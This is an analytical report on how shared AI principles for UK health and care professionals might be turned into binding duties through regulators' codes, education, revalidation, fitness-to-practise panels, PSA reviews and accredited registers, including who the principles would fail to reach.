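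Some of the harm might come before there is anything to sign. A client who knows that software is listening may say less, and in counselling the conversation is the treatment. NCPS's *Shared AI Charter for Counselling & Psychotherapy* describes a group of counselling and psychotherapy organisations, the AI Expert Reference Group, that formed partly to protect the relationship between therapist and client. The group's stated worry is about chatbots, but an AI scribe in the room raises a similar one. A doctor reading an X-ray doesn't have this problem, so principles written for all the professions are unlikely to deal with it properly.

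The pharmacist faces a different problem because AI may affect work that nobody signs. If software selects which prescriptions get a second look, the pharmacist may never see the rest. "Check what you sign" would not help with those, but the PDA's advice to find out where AI is being used would help more.

It is less clear who should write the detailed guidance for the counsellor. The GMC can write it for all doctors and the GPhC for all pharmacists in Great Britain. But BACP's *New NHS guidance on registration requirements for counsellors and psychotherapists* lists five bodies whose accredited registers qualify counsellors to work in NHS services in England. If each wrote its own rule on recording sessions, two counsellors in the same clinic could have different duties towards their clients.

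## October to December 2026: how principles could become binding

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations and promised to carry them out across the UK. According to the MHRA, the government's response gives initial next steps for all of them, so many detailed decisions are presumably still to come.

Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) gives dates for three pieces of work by the MHRA:

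- The third phase of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA works with developers to test ways of regulating AI devices, was to start immediately. It will look at how to monitor devices once they are in use.
- The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices after they go on sale.
- It will begin 2027 by consulting on which AI products count as medical devices and what risk class they belong in.

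The 2027 consultation probably matters most for the joint principles. The PSA's workshop report suggested requiring professionals to make sure a tool is approved for the task, but some AI scribes don't currently need approval as medical devices. If the signatories adopt that requirement before the MHRA settles the definition, a GP may struggle to tell which tools it covers.

By accepting the recommendations, the government also committed the Department of Health and Social Care to developing the AI readiness toolbox with the other health departments, and to bringing organisations together to work on redress for patients. It is unclear when the department has to finish either task.

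The commitments to professionals are less firm. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the recommendations "could" clarify professionals' responsibilities, strengthen their training and give them better information about AI tools. Professional regulators would have to write much of the material on responsibilities. They are independent of ministers, so the government's acceptance of the recommendations does not oblige the GMC or the NMC to act.

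Parliament may take more interest. The Professional Standards Authority's *PSA and APHG Westminster Parliamentary event* (2026), published by 25 November, summarises an event the PSA held in Westminster with the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group, an informal group of MPs and peers. The group has been planning an inquiry into AI in healthcare. Policy Connect reports that participants at a planning session in March suggested topics including regulation, workforce and education, and patient trust and consent. MPs and peers could use such an inquiry to ask the signatories in public when they expect to finish the principles. It is unclear how much progress the signatories have made.

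### Five routes from a principle to a duty

The joint principles will have no legal force of their own. The signatories might agree, for example, that professionals must never file an AI-drafted record they have not read. The table shows five ways that principle could come to affect a professional on a statutory register. A regulator can use several of them at once.

| Route | Who decides | Is consultation required? | What happens if the body does nothing |
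|---|---|---|---|
| Code or guidance | The regulator's council | By law for some regulators, by custom for others | The existing general duties still apply |
| Education standards | The regulator's council | By law for some regulators, by custom for others | Universities choose what to teach about AI |
| Revalidation | The regulator, within its legal rules | Usually, if the requirements change | Professionals can stay registered without ever considering AI |
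| Fitness to practise | A panel, and occasionally a court | No | The panel relies on general duties and expert witnesses |
| PSA performance review | The PSA | The PSA consults before changing its Standards | The regulator may fail a Standard, but the PSA cannot force it to act |

### Codes and guidance

The most direct route is for a regulator to put the principle into its own code or guidance. For nurses it would go roughly like this:

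1. NMC staff compare the principle with the Code, which already requires clear and accurate records. They decide whether to add a clause or to explain the existing one.
2. The NMC consults nurses, employers, patients and educators on the wording.
3. Its council approves the text and sets a start date.
4. From that date, the NMC can cite the text against a nurse who files an AI-drafted record unread.

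The NMC and the HCPC must by law consult before they set standards or give guidance. The GOsC must consult representatives of osteopaths before it changes its code, and a change to its standard of proficiency cannot take effect for a year. The GCC works under almost identical legislation. By contrast, the Medical Act 1983 lets the GMC advise doctors on conduct in whatever way it thinks fit, though it still consulted widely on the 2024 edition of *Good medical practice*. The GMC has no page on checking AI output by choice, since its legislation does not prevent one, and it could probably add one faster than most of the other signatories.

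Under the Osteopaths Act 1993, breaking the code does not in itself amount to unacceptable professional conduct, but a panel must take the breach into account. Other regulators' panels treat breaches in much the same way. A nurse who once filed a routine note without reading it would have broken the new clause, but would be very unlikely to lose her registration over it.

### Education and revalidation

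Regulators have strong influence over universities because they can attach conditions to a course's approval or withdraw it. A regulator could require pharmacy or physiotherapy courses to teach students how to check an AI-drafted record, and then ask for evidence that they do. The HCPC's revised education standards are a step towards such a requirement.

*Standards for Regulators* (2026), the Professional Standards Authority's guide to the evidence it may look for when it reviews regulators, mentions AI only once, as a risk that regulators should expect course providers to have systems to manage. For qualified professionals, the guide refers more generally to whether a regulator's standards take account of technology.

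Education is a slow route, though. A student who starts a five-year medical degree in autumn 2027 will qualify in 2032, and the doctors already in practice will never take the new course.

Revalidation and similar schemes reach people who are already qualified, but each works differently:

- Pharmacists submit records every year, including a reflective account. The GPhC has usually chosen which of its standards the account must cover, so it could steer a whole profession towards AI within a year.
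- Nurses revalidate every three years and write five reflective accounts, which they have to relate to the Code. If the Code had a clause on AI, they could write about it but would not have to.
- Doctors revalidate every five years, on the basis of annual appraisals. The GMC could tell them to discuss their use of AI at these appraisals.
- The HCPC's registrants renew every two years, and the HCPC checks the learning records of only a small random sample.

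These schemes mostly collect evidence of learning and reflection, so they would be poor at detecting lost skills. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study might not have noticed that they were finding fewer adenomas without AI, and a well-written reflective account would not have revealed it. Figures on how many adenomas each doctor finds without AI might reveal such a decline.

The Professional Standards Authority's *Standards for Regulators and Accredited Registers* (2026) give regulators some reason to ask for such figures. Under Standard 11, the PSA expects regulators to have proportionate ways of making sure that registrants maintain their skills. But the word "proportionate" gives regulators a lot of discretion, and they could reasonably reply that testing unaided skills is a job for hospitals.

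### What a panel could do without waiting

A fitness to practise panel can already rule on careless use of AI by applying the general duties on competence and records, without consulting anyone or relying on a joint principle. But a panel can only decide the cases that reach it. Complaints about AI are still rare, so years could pass before panels have considered many of the common situations.

A panel would normally judge professionals by the standards in force when they acted. If the GMC adopts the principle on unread records in 2027, a panel would still judge a doctor who filed a record without reading it in November 2026 by the older, general duties. One panel's decision does not bind another, so two GPs who skimmed similar notes could get different results.

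A court judgment carries more weight. If a panel took no action against a pharmacist who had filed hundreds of AI-drafted notes without reading them, the PSA could appeal, and the judge's reasons would influence panels at all ten regulators. One well-chosen appeal might make panels' decisions more consistent than a loosely worded joint principle would, although the PSA can't choose which cases come up.

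### The PSA's reviews under the combined Standards

The PSA now has 16 combined Standards, in force since 1 July 2026. Three of them could help to turn the joint principles into practice:

- **Standard 2.** The PSA expects regulators and registers to consider what they can learn from outside reports, including its own publications, and to build it into their policies.
- **Standard 4.** They should seek appropriate alignment with other organisations.
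- **Standard 5.** Their standards and guidance should be up to date, address emerging areas of risk and, where appropriate, be aligned across groups of practitioners.

A regulator that still had no advice on AI in 2028 would find it hard to argue that it was addressing emerging risks. One whose advice on AI scribes differed from other regulators' might have to explain why. But none of the three Standards mentions AI, and the PSA has not committed to treating a lack of AI guidance as a failure.

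The reviews will also take a while to start. The dates below come from the Professional Standards Authority's *Reviewing and implementing our Standards*.

| Regulators | First assessment under the combined Standards | Report due by |
|---|---|---|
| GPhC, GCC | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| GMC, GDC | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| GOC, NMC, Pharmaceutical Society of Northern Ireland, Social Work England | December 2027 | March 2028 |
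| HCPC, GOsC | Probably March 2028 | July 2028 |

The PSA gives March 2027 as the assessment date for the HCPC and the GOsC. This looks like a misprint, because their last review under the old standards runs until the end of that month.

The PSA will make allowances for each regulator's place in the cycle and take account of any plans it has to meet a new Standard. That seems fair to the GPhC and the GCC, which have the least time to prepare. But it also means a regulator could probably satisfy the PSA in 2027 with a credible plan to adopt the joint principles, even if its registrants had seen no new guidance.

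If a regulator has no plan either, the PSA can mark it down and publish the result. The PSA "has no power to require regulators to take action", according to its *Escalation of performance review concerns*. It can instead write to the regulator's chair, the health secretary or the chair of the Commons health committee. It may do so when a regulator has missed the same Standard for three years, or sooner if the concern is serious enough, according to its *How we escalate performance review concerns*.

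For the GMC, that could mean failing Standard 5 in the reports due by December 2027, December 2028 and December 2029 before anyone wrote to the health secretary. Embarrassment would probably make the GMC act well before then. But AI changes quickly, and the tool that caused the concern might be out of use within three years.

### How new legislation could speed things up

The GMC works under three levels of rules. An Act of Parliament sets out its powers. The second level is legal rules on procedure, such as how the GMC investigates complaints, and the Privy Council (in practice, ministers) has to approve most changes to them. The lowest level is the standards and guidance, which the GMC can already change alone.

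The planned reform mainly affects the middle layer. Since December 2024 the GMC has regulated physician associates and anaesthesia associates under a new kind of order, which lets it make its own procedural rules after consulting on them. The government intended this order as a template for doctors, and later for other professions. In March 2026 the government took a step towards that by consulting on the GMC's legislation.

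This would make little difference to the principle on unread records, because the GMC can already put it into guidance without anyone's permission. It could help more if the GMC wanted to change the legal procedure for revalidation, for example to require evidence of unaided skills from doctors who rely heavily on AI. At present, ministers could take a long time to get to such a change. Under the new system, the GMC could consult and then make the rule itself.

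The reform could also make it harder to learn from cases. Under the order for associates, case examiners can settle even serious cases by agreement, as they already can at Social Work England. This is quicker and less stressful for everyone than a hearing. But the PSA cannot appeal to the courts against these settlements, so if regulators settled most of their AI cases this way, judges would have fewer chances to explain what careful use of AI requires.

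None of this is likely to arrive in time for the first version of the joint principles. Parliament has to approve the order for doctors, and the GMC then has to write and consult on its new rules. The HCPC and the smaller regulators will probably wait longer.

### Accredited Registers

The PSA uses the same 16 Standards, though with different details, to decide whether to accredit a register. It adds one more on whether the register is eligible and in the public interest. On CLEAR's podcast *Aligning Expectations and Focusing on Outcomes* (2026), the PSA said it had looked for a reason for each difference between its two old sets of standards and found that one set of outcomes could serve for both, with different details for each.

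In its *Standards for Accredited Registers* (2026), the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) expects each register to identify and manage the risks in its members' work. As evidence, it suggests a written list of risks that the register regularly reviews for new ones, and AI scribes would be an obvious entry. The PSA consults before it changes the Standards, but it can change the suggested evidence at any time, so it could add "has adopted the joint AI principles" within weeks of their publication. A register could still offer other evidence instead.

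For expectations that are new in 2026/27, the PSA will make only recommendations in the first year. From the second year, it can attach conditions to a register's accreditation. If it treated an expectation about AI the same way, a register could put off adopting the principles for a year without much risk.

The list of suggested evidence already includes joint statements as a sign that a register works with others, so a register could cite the September statement in its next assessment before changing its own code. The statement would be reasonable evidence of cooperation, but the PSA should not accept it as evidence that clients are safer.

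The CNHC, which registers complementary therapists, says the Standards recognise the "distinct role" of voluntary registers (CNHC, 2026). Voluntary registration limits what any principle can achieve. A counsellor struck off for filing AI-drafted notes without reading them could keep seeing clients and using the same AI scribe, and an association that found the principles too demanding could give up its accreditation.

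### People on no register

Suppose a healthcare assistant on a hospital ward uses an AI scribe to record how much a patient has drunk. The scribe writes 1,500 millilitres instead of 500, the assistant doesn't notice, and staff miss the patient's dehydration. No professional regulator can investigate the assistant. The joint principles could still reach the ward through other people:

- The hospital can make the principle part of its own policy, train the assistant to follow it and discipline or dismiss one who won't. The CQC can ask whether the hospital has done this.
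- The nurse in charge answers to the NMC for the tasks she delegates. If she told an untrained assistant to use the scribe, the NMC could examine that decision.

An employer's rules apply only to its own staff. If a hospital dismisses an assistant, the assistant can still apply to a care home, which will learn about the AI records only if somebody mentions them in a reference. The Disclosure and Barring Service can ban people from working with vulnerable adults, but it deals with cases much more serious than a careless note.

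Managers are another gap, because they often choose the AI tool and decide how many patients each clinician sees, yet many belong to no profession with a register. A manager who cuts appointments from ten minutes to eight because the scribe is expected to save time may cause more unread notes than any individual GP. According to the Professional Standards Authority's *Parliamentary Bulletin*, the government has committed to a barring scheme for NHS managers in England. The scheme could deal with the worst misconduct, but it seems unlikely to be used against a manager for setting an overoptimistic timetable.

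The principles would have the least effect on a self-employed counsellor who has never joined a register, since she has no employer, no regulator and no accreditation to lose. She still has to obey data protection law, so a client whose sessions she uploaded to a free chatbot could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. A client she harmed through carelessness could sue her. But both remedies depend on the client finding out what she did, and nobody could stop her from practising.
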